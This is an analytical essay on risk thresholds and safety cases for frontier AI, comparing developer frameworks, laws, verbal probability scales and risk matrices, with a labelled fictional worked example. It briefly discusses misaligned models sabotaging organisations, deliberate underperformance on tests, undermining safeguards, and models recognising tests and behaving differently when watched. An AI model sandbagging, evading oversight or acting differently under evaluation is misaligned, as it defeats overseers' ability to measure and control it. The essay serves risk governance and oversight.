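A risk estimate can settle a decision only if there is a limit to compare it with. Regulators in older industries usually set a numerical limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites British nuclear power, where regulators call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Frontier AI developers nearly always use purely verbal limits, which regulators seem to use very rarely.

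### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3, in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

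Anthropic's standard is now a "strong argument". For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends such standards to the whole industry but won't commit to following all of them alone. However, if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and to delay development if necessary.

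Anthropic's policy uses numbers mostly to describe what a model can do. For example, a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI seemed to have doubled the rate of progress. If computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

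For its novel biological weapons threshold, Anthropic compares what a team could do using the model with what it could do in a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, a model's uplift doesn't appear to shrink when a competitor releases a similar model, as it would under a marginal-risk limit.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It has to assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy does not require them to state a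 probability.

### From "very low" to "low"

For about a year, Anthropic has rated the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, uses its position inside an important organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use in summer 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. The company raised the rating to "low" in August, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

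The change is informative, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own risk. But the scale has so few levels that the estimated risk could have tripled between the first two reports without changing the rating. The step from "very low" to "low" could be a twofold or a fiftyfold increase, depending on the range each word covers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its assessment with eight main claims. One is that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive (present in most situations) is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, though each alone supports a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and alignment test results each indicate that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how Anthropic trained these models each indicate that it is "somewhat unlikely".

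Weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each figure is what someone who started at 50% would conclude from that evidence alone. The combined odds are then

(0.20 / 0.80)² × (0.35 / 0.65)² ≈ 0.018

or a probability of about 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. If all four lines share a weakness, such as a model that hides its aims whenever anyone looks, the probability could stay near 20%. A reviewer should therefore ask how much the four lines overlap.

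The words matter again when the claims are combined into a total. Anthropic considers strong covert abilities "unlikely" in its models, and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment. If a catastrophe requires the misalignment, the covert abilities and a failure of the safeguards, two readers who attach their own numbers to the words could reach different totals.

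| Step | Anthropic's wording | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | 1% | 5% |
| Strong covert abilities | Unlikely | 10% | 25% |
| Safeguards fail | Somewhat likely to succeed | 30% | 45% |
| All three | | 0.03% | 0.56% |

None of these numbers comes from Anthropic, but both readings are ordinary English, and people are known to interpret such words very differently. The totals differ by a factor of almost 20, and the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration lies between them.

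Anthropic addresses completeness more openly than many engineers do. One of the eight claims is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", so a reviewer can challenge the list of threats directly. In another report, Anthropic assesses eight pathways to harm, from planting hidden flaws in code to sabotaging decisions within governments, and adds a heading for "other pathways". The report card of Wisakanto and colleagues has no such place for risks outside its list.

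The same August report shows how an assumption about safeguards can fail. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed its first models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, which left 133 million conversations unfiltered. Any risk estimate that assumed filters on every conversation was therefore wrong for eleven months, though contractors may be far less dangerous than anonymous users.

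### Who judges the argument

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company can always produce an argument to convince itself if enough depends on it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI values the new reports for their transparency, though they still rely largely on self-reporting, and thinks it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice.

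Outside review could answer part of Mowshowitz's objection. Anthropic's policy requires it when a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of any report, though Anthropic may keep that review private. METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

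The reassurance this provides depends on what METR could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in the reasoning but can't discover that a test result is wrong. METR expects future reviews to have different terms.

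### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI sets its limits by capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with High capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them.

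"Sufficiently minimized" sets a limit on risk, but an outsider can't tell how much risk it allows. OpenAI's rules for choosing which risks to track also affect coverage. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring risks to be measurable makes sense for setting thresholds, but it can leave out severe risks that nobody can measure. In 2025 OpenAI put deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards on a separate list for further research. Either could make the measurements of tracked risks misleading.

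In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers didn't foresee.

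This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start at deployment, and it is a reasonable response to the Hugging Face incident, which happened before any release. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. A safety engineer would ask about these controls, but a developer could follow the guidelines in full without saying how much risk it accepts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a similar sequence: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin using a model, and protections against misuse when the public does.

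Google DeepMind also sets capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for a safety case before the external release of a model that reaches one. Like OpenAI, the company aims to reduce severe risks to an acceptable level but does not quantify that level.

### Twelve frameworks compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

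They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 28% |

A company can find good examples of governance among its competitors, but not of how to state and justify a limit on risk, where even the best practices combined reach only 28%.

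SaferAI, where Stelling did the work, advocates numerical risk models, and its researchers helped write the scheme that the scoring criteria follow. A sceptic such as Narayanan or Kapoor might not want companies to score well on numerical tolerances. Stelling and colleagues also give credit for a qualitative tolerance if it sets measurable conditions, but they found companies using words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any. They scored what companies had written rather than what they do, before Anthropic replaced its policy. Anthropic must now explain how it chooses which threats to assess, but this does not commit it to searching for unknown ones.

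A company that states no risk tolerance can't show that its safeguards are strong enough for the hazards on its list. If it also doesn't search for new hazards, it can't claim that the list includes most of the risk.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk limits while risk estimates are still unreliable. They advise companies to define how much risk they would accept, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. Companies would also consider the risk limit directly, but only as one factor among several.

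In the middle step, analysts use a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back below. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people is *b* without AI, AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *u*, and a share *a* of attackers can get past the safeguards. If nothing else changes,

added risk = b × a × (u − 1)

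Suppose *b* is 1 in 10,000 and the company accepts an added risk of the same size. Without safeguards, *a* is 1, so the company can accept an uplift of at most 2. If safeguards stop 90% of attackers, it can accept an uplift of up to 11. The company would then look for test scores that correspond to those levels of uplift, to use as its thresholds.

The thresholds are only as accurate as the estimates used to set them. If the true baseline is 1 in 1,000, the highest acceptable uplift falls from 2 to 1.1 without safeguards, and from 11 to 2 with them. Deciding by capability still relies on an uncertain risk estimate, but the company makes that estimate earlier, when no particular release depends on it. This makes it harder to adjust the figure to suit a product. Koessler and colleagues worry that risk limits otherwise encourage artificially low estimates.

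They preferred capability thresholds in 2024 because capabilities were easier to evaluate than risk. Capabilities are still easier to evaluate, but by a smaller margin. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A few months later, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating.

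Developers can use capability thresholds to decide when to strengthen their safeguards, but not to decide whether those safeguards are strong enough. Measuring the model's abilities again doesn't settle that either. Once a model has crossed the highest threshold, as OpenAI thought its Astra model might have done for cyberattacks in August, the developer can no longer postpone estimating how much risk is left.

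The advice to start from a risk limit is therefore better supported than the advice to decide mainly by capability. Developers adopted capability thresholds quickly, but the scores for risk tolerance suggest that hardly any derived those thresholds from a stated risk limit.

### Limits on measured capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes extending capability thresholds to the whole industry. The thresholds would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first, it would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay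 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

The main measure would be perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model divides a text into *N* pieces and gives the whole text a probability of *P*,

perplexity = P^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next pieces of text, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute within one company, but it is harder to compare between companies because their models may divide text differently. If two models both give a text a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, but one divides it into 20 pieces and the other into 30, their perplexities are 2³ = 8 and 2² = 4, although they predicted the text equally well. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character instead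 of per piece, but they would still need to use the same text, and it would have to be one that no model had seen in training.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of the proposal, Pachocki accepts that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own values, but InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify them because they are based on the company's internal code.

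A perplexity limit would at least be a number everyone could see. But it would be less directly related to harm than the thresholds OpenAI already uses, because a test of hacking ability provides some information about cyberattacks that a perplexity of 4 doesn't. To justify a particular limit, someone would have to estimate the risk at that level, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to choose how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

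### What the law quantifies

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk partly by severity, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It gives no probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A lawyer could argue that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is material, and perhaps even 1 in a million, because so many people could die. A draft federal bill reported in October 2026 uses the same severity figures.

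The gap is easiest to see beside the limits from older industries.

| Source of the limit | Harm | Likelihood | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear regulators | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 | A year of a plant's operation |
| American aviation regulators | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | No more than 1 in a billion | A flight hour |
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | None |
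| Anthropic's policy | Catastrophe, in its plain meaning | Not "significantly more likely" | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Severe harm | "Sufficiently minimized" | None |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to avoid numbers, because a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder to break than a promise to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 100,000. If a company gives a number, officials can ask for the calculation and look for mistakes in it.

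Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for legal compliance. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company models systemic risks, the European Union's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models, and uses the results in its pre-deployment evaluations.

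The EU AI Act goes further by requiring that measures against systemic risk be proportionate and take account of both severity and probability. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, but they may use numbers, ranges or words, so "unlikely" and "high" could be enough. They must also explain in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. To do this, they define tiers based mainly on capability, though they may add risk estimates. They must also leave a margin for error.

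The Code therefore requires the risk estimate that SB 53 leaves out, and its tiers resemble the thresholds of Koessler and colleagues. But each company chooses its own limit, so two signatories could judge the same system by limits that differ by a factor of a thousand and both comply, if the AI Office, the EU body that receives their frameworks, accepts their reasons.

### A cap on estimated risk

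Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed that outside assessors estimate the risk each AI company poses and that the government cap it.

This would take the job of estimating risk away from the people who want to release the system. Estimating risk by company would also account for the combined risk of several models, which limits on single models miss. Ten releases could each pass and together carry more risk than anyone would have accepted. The total risk would still depend on the number of companies. If ten companies each stayed just within a cap of 0.1% a year, and their risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1%. A government that wanted to limit the total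 would have to cap it and divide that cap among the companies.

Combining several estimates into one figure is a harder problem. Suppose five assessors put a company's yearly risk at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.2% and 2%, a spread that would not be unusual for rare accidents. The median is 0.05%, half the 0.1% cap, but the mean is 0.45%, more than four times the cap. The mean exceeds the cap only because of the highest estimate. Without it, the mean would be 0.065% and the company would pass. The median is less sensitive to extreme views, but it still depends on who is on the panel. If someone who put the risk at 0.5% replaced the assessor with the lowest estimate, the median would rise to 0.2% and the company would fail.

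The government would therefore have to commit to how it will choose assessors and combine their estimates before it saw any of them. The assessors would also need much better access than METR had for its review of Anthropic's report. Even then, a cap could settle only the clear cases, where nearly all the estimates fall on the same side of it, and the law would need a rule for what happens to a company when the estimates are more divided.

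Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has asked for such a cap. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI wants mandatory, "capability-based" national rules. Under either proposal, officials could approve or refuse a system without telling the public how likely they think a catastrophe is.

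## How a safety case should present its uncertainty

The format of a published risk estimate affects what readers can learn from it. Suppose an analyst's central estimate is that an event killing 1,000 or more people has a 1 in 9,000 chance of happening each year, and she is 90% confident that the true chance is between 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 900.

| Format | The same estimate in that format | What readers learn | What they can't tell |
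|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 1 in 9,000 | The central estimate | How uncertain it is |
| Interval | 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 900, with 90% confidence | How uncertain the analyst is | Which part of the interval is most likely |
| Order-of-magnitude band | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | The rough size of the risk | Whether the estimate is near an edge |
| Curve | 1 in 2,000 for at least 100 deaths, 1 in 9,000 for 1,000, 1 in 50,000 for a million | How the risk changes with severity | How uncertain each point is, unless she draws several curves |
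| Words | "Very unlikely" | That she doesn't expect the event | Whether she means 1 in 20 or 1 in 10 million |

Bands are easy to defend, but they can hide large changes in an estimate and exaggerate small ones. Changing an estimate from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 11,000 would move it to the next band, while changing it from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 1,100 would leave it in the same band, even though the risk would be about eight times as high.

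The curve is the most informative format. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) recommends comparing it with the losses an organisation is willing to accept. A developer might then find that its system meets the limit for events that kill 1,000 people but not for events that kill a million. But a curve requires an estimate at every level of severity, and experts are least sure about the worst events. For most AI hazards, the evidence can probably support intervals at no more than two or three levels of severity.

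### What readers make of "very unlikely"

The best evidence on verbal estimates comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses seven phrases that each stand for a defined range of probabilities. For example, "very likely" means above 90% and "very unlikely" means below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group had no guidance, and another could at any time open the official table of what the probability phrases mean. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence, with the official ranges for one group and narrower ranges for the other.

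| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentences, the typical volunteer didn't distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely", and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table of meanings helped only slightly. Adding numbers to the sentences reduced the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. Several of the "unlikely" sentences contained a second negative ("unlikely that … will not"), which may have confused people, although the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

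A much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), replicated the main result with nearly 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the phrases again brought interpretations closer to the intended meaning, and also made them more similar across languages.

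The IPCC amended its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 study, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*. Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) still recommended putting a numerical range beside every probability phrase, and it also recommended bringing the official meanings closer to ordinary usage. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) derived such meanings from American readers' answers and tested them on British and Australian readers. About 40% of those readers' interpretations agreed with the new meanings, compared with 26% for the official ones.

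Giving the phrases new meanings would not solve the problem for a safety case. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it would apply equally to a yearly risk of 1 in 200 and one of 1 in 10 million. A safety case should therefore give the number first and treat the phrase as optional. These studies didn't test numbers as small as 1 in 100,000, so they don't show how well readers understand them.

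In 2009, volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, so readers do notice an estimate's stated precision. They also took "likely" to mean a higher probability when the event was vaguely defined than when it was precise. Budescu and colleagues advise writers to define the event first, and to say where the uncertainty comes from and whether research could reduce it.

### Why a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

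Many organisations present risks in a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other and a rating in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. For example, suppose a company calls a yearly likelihood high if it is above 50%, and a loss high if it is above $50 million. It rates a hazard "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is.

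| Hazard | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 65% | $10 million | $6.5 million | Medium |
| Power failure | 40% | $35 million | $14 million | Low |

The company would deal with fraud first, although it expects to lose more than twice as much from power failures. In both rows, the percentage and the loss in millions add up to 75. Among all hazards that fit this pattern, those rated medium have expected losses below $12.5 million and those rated low have expected losses above it. A manager who had to choose between a medium and a low hazard would do better choosing at random than following the ratings. Cox calls this "worse than useless". It can happen when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is probably true of AI.

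In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for such reversals among 12 infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added artificial data points that followed the same trend. However, the "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. The risk levels in the AI spreadsheet of Wisakanto and colleagues also group together risks of very different sizes.

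Cox also proved that only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets three modest consistency conditions. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that every cell in the lowest-likelihood row must then be green, the lowest priority, however severe the harm, because that row includes likelihoods close to zero. Most AI catastrophes would belong in that row.

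Vatanpour and colleagues would keep risk matrices as an aid to discussion, while Krisper would abandon them. Krisper has the better argument for safety cases, because a safety case needs an estimate of total risk, and ratings such as "medium" and "low" can't be added together.

### A worked summary

The following summary is fictional, including its figures. A developer called Larch wants to release an AI assistant that can run programs on its own. The summary covers the risk of a single event that kills 1,000 or more people in the first year after release, compared with a world without AI systems of this ability. Risks are given as chances in a million per year.

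| Hazard | Central estimate | 90% range | Main evidence | Assumption that moves it most | Central estimate if that assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10 | 3 to 30 | Incident records and a stepwise model | Companies keep installing security fixes as fast as now | 25 |
| Biological attack | 30 | 3 to 300 | Laboratory trials and an expert panel | Safeguards stop 90% of attackers | 150 (if they stop half) |
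| Loss of control | 20 | 1 to 400 | Tests of behaviour and expert judgement | The model behaves in use as it does in tests | 200 |
| Remainder | 20 | 2 to 200 | Share of past serious incidents missing from developers' lists | Lists miss catastrophes as often as smaller incidents | 60 |
| Total | 80 | 9 to 930 | | | 435 (if all four fail) |

A regulator set the remainder after finding that 25% of serious incidents had been missing from lists like Larch's. If Larch's list also omits 25% of the risk, the total is 60 / 0.75, or 80, and the remainder is 20. If it omits half the risk, the remainder is 60.

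The range for each hazard already allows for the chance that its assumption is false. The range for the total runs from the sum of the lower ends to the sum of the upper ends, which is right if the errors all rise and fall together. If the errors were independent, the total's lower end would be higher and its upper end somewhat lower.

Five assessors also gave central estimates of the total: 15, 40, 80, 150 and 400. The assessor who gave 400 accepts the other three rows but puts loss of control at 340, because she thinks the model can recognise most tests. A reader who saw only the middle figure would not know about this objection.

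Finally, Larch states what would reopen the case. It will revise the estimate if it retrains the model or gives it new tools, if someone publishes a way around the safeguards, if companies fall behind on security fixes, or if outsiders find that the model behaves differently when it doesn't suspect a test. It will also reopen the case after a serious incident of a kind missing from the list. The case expires after a year even if none of this happens.

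### What different limits would support

If the limit is 1,000 in a million (0.1%), which Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration, the whole range is below it and the summary supports release, as long as Larch watches for the conditions that would reopen the case. The margin is thin, so a reviewer who suspects a flaw in the whole analysis should add an allowance for it before agreeing.

Even the lower end of Larch's range is 90 times the limit of one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Selling only to carefully vetted customers would not be enough. If that eliminated the risk of cyber and biological attacks, the lower ends for loss of control and the remainder would still add up to 3 in a million, which is 30 times the limit. Larch should not release the system, and the regulator should say whether it intends to prohibit every system with this remainder.

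The decision is hard when the limit falls inside the range, such as 100 in a million. The central estimate is below this limit, but if the errors move together and follow the lognormal distribution used earlier, there is about a 44% chance that the true risk is above it. Larch could restrict the release while it gathers more evidence. Suppose vetting customers cuts the risk of both kinds of attack by 90%, and requiring a person to approve the assistant's actions cuts the risk of loss of control by 80%.

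| Risk per million a year | Full release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 80 | 28 |
| Mean | 250 | 84 |
| Upper end of range | 930 | 313 |

The means also assume lognormal uncertainty. For full release, the four rows contribute about 13, 80, 105 and 53 to the mean. Restricted release meets the limit of 100 if the regulator decides by the mean, but not if it decides by the upper end. Under restricted release, the remainder makes up nearly two thirds of the mean, although the restrictions would probably reduce some of the unlisted risks too.

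### The mean or the upper end

A regulator that wants to minimise expected deaths should use the mean. The means of separate hazards also sum to the mean of the total however the hazards' errors are related, whereas the upper end of the total depends on that relationship. The drawback is still that the mean is sensitive to very high values.

Using the upper end puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who can lower that figure by collecting evidence even if the central estimate stays the same. But the choice of a 90% range is arbitrary, and the upper end doesn't reflect how large the risk could be beyond it. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a system carries a yearly risk of 1 in 10, and otherwise it carries none. The upper end of its 90% range is zero, because the range leaves out the top 5% of the probability. The mean is 0.04 × 0.1, or 0.4%, four times the limit of 0.1%.

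A regulator could guard against both weaknesses by setting a limit for the mean and a looser one for the upper end, say 100 and 1,000 in a million. Larch's full release would fail because its mean is too high, and the restricted release would meet both limits.

The regulator should set the rule, whatever it is, before anyone sees the estimate. Some weather services already work this way. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives the example of issuing a warning if and only if there is at least a 10% chance of a gust above 90 km/h. It says that a service should agree such rules with the main users of its warnings. A forecaster who follows this rule has to issue a warning when the chance is 12%, even if the warning is inconvenient.

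### When a narrower estimate is worth its cost

More research is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. If the gain from changing it is always the same,

value of a study = P(the decision changes) × gain if it changes − cost of the study

Suppose full release is worth $40 million more to Larch than restricted release, and a $5 million study has a 20% chance of showing that full release would meet the limit on the mean. Before counting the cost of waiting, the study's expected net gain is 0.2 × 40 − 5, or $3 million, so the study is worth running if waiting costs less than that. If the chance were 10%, Larch would lose $1 million on average, even if waiting cost nothing.

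Larch should also choose what to study with the decision in mind. If it learned that the risk of a cyberattack was zero, the mean for full release would fall only from 250 to 238. Even if studies confirmed the central estimates for all three modelled hazards exactly, the mean would be 113 (60 for those hazards plus 53 for the remainder), and full release would still fail. To pass, Larch needs to find that some risks are lower than it thought, make the system safer, or produce evidence that lets the regulator reduce the remainder. Under the limit of one in ten million, no study of the three modelled hazards could change the decision.

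This calculation counts only Larch's gains. A study might also show that the restricted release is too dangerous, and most of the benefit of finding that out would go to the public. A regulator can therefore be right to require a study that a developer would not pay for voluntarily.

### Meeting a limit on paper

Larch could also lower its estimate without making the system any safer.

| Change to the summary | Argument Larch could offer | Central total |
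|---|---|---|
| None | | 80 |
| Leave out loss of control | Nobody has an accepted way to measure it | 60 |
| Use rivals' models as the baseline | They already provide 80% of the help that attackers would get | 48 |
| Set the remainder at 5 | No unlisted catastrophe has happened so far | 65 |
| All three | | 13 |

Each argument sounds reasonable by itself, but together they cut the estimate by a factor of six. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the scope and criteria chosen at the planning stage determine which impacts get attention and how much risk counts as acceptable. A reviewer who checks only the later calculations could find them all correct and still miss the effect of these choices.

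The problem would be worse if the regulator always set the remainder at a third of the listed risk. Leaving out loss of control would then also lower the remainder, from 20 to 13, and the total would fall to 53. When Larch drops a hazard, the regulator should instead add that hazard's risk to the remainder.

Scores for confidence in an argument create a similar incentive. Barrett and colleagues point out that under common methods, every extra claim with any doubt lowers the overall score, so a more thorough safety case can look weaker. Using the same example inputs, they got a confidence of 0 by subtracting all the doubts from 1, and 0.2 by multiplying the confidence levels together. A developer that could choose its method after seeing the results could easily raise its score.

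### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is for a regulator to set the same definitions for all developers. It would specify the harm, the period, the baseline, a minimum list of hazards, the rule for the remainder and the method of combining estimates. This would reverse all three of Larch's changes and bring the total back to 80. Because any fixed list will become outdated, developers could add hazards to it, but they couldn't remove any. Larch could still be too optimistic about the inputs, such as its claim that safeguards stop 90% of attackers.

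Outside estimates help with the inputs only if the developer doesn't control which ones appear. If Larch hired the five assessors itself and published only the lowest estimate, readers would see 15 instead of 80. The regulator should therefore appoint the assessors, or at least require Larch to register each one before work begins and publish every result. Assessors who hope for more work from Larch may still lean towards low figures, and all five could be wrong if they rely on the same tests.

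Publishing dissent partly protects against this. The assessor who gave 400 has a specific reason, so a regulator can ask Larch to investigate how often the model recognises a test. A high number without a reason would be much less useful, and an assessor who wanted attention could easily produce one. Publishing dissent doesn't settle the decision, so the regulator still needs a rule for combining the estimates.

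The last remedy is to score estimates against what happens later. Krisper cites a proposal by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of risk matrices, to evaluate risk assessment methods with regular, immediate feedback. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such feedback. Even a decade without one would hardly help to distinguish a yearly risk of 80 in a million from one of 930 in a million.

A regulator can score forecasts of more common events instead. Suppose Larch predicts that people will find about five ways around its safeguards in the first year, and they find 12. If five were the right average and the discoveries were independent, the chance of 12 or more would be about 0.5%. The regulator could then reject the assumption that safeguards stop 90% of attackers and use the estimate of 150 for biological attacks. It could similarly check the remainder by counting the serious incidents missing from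 the list.

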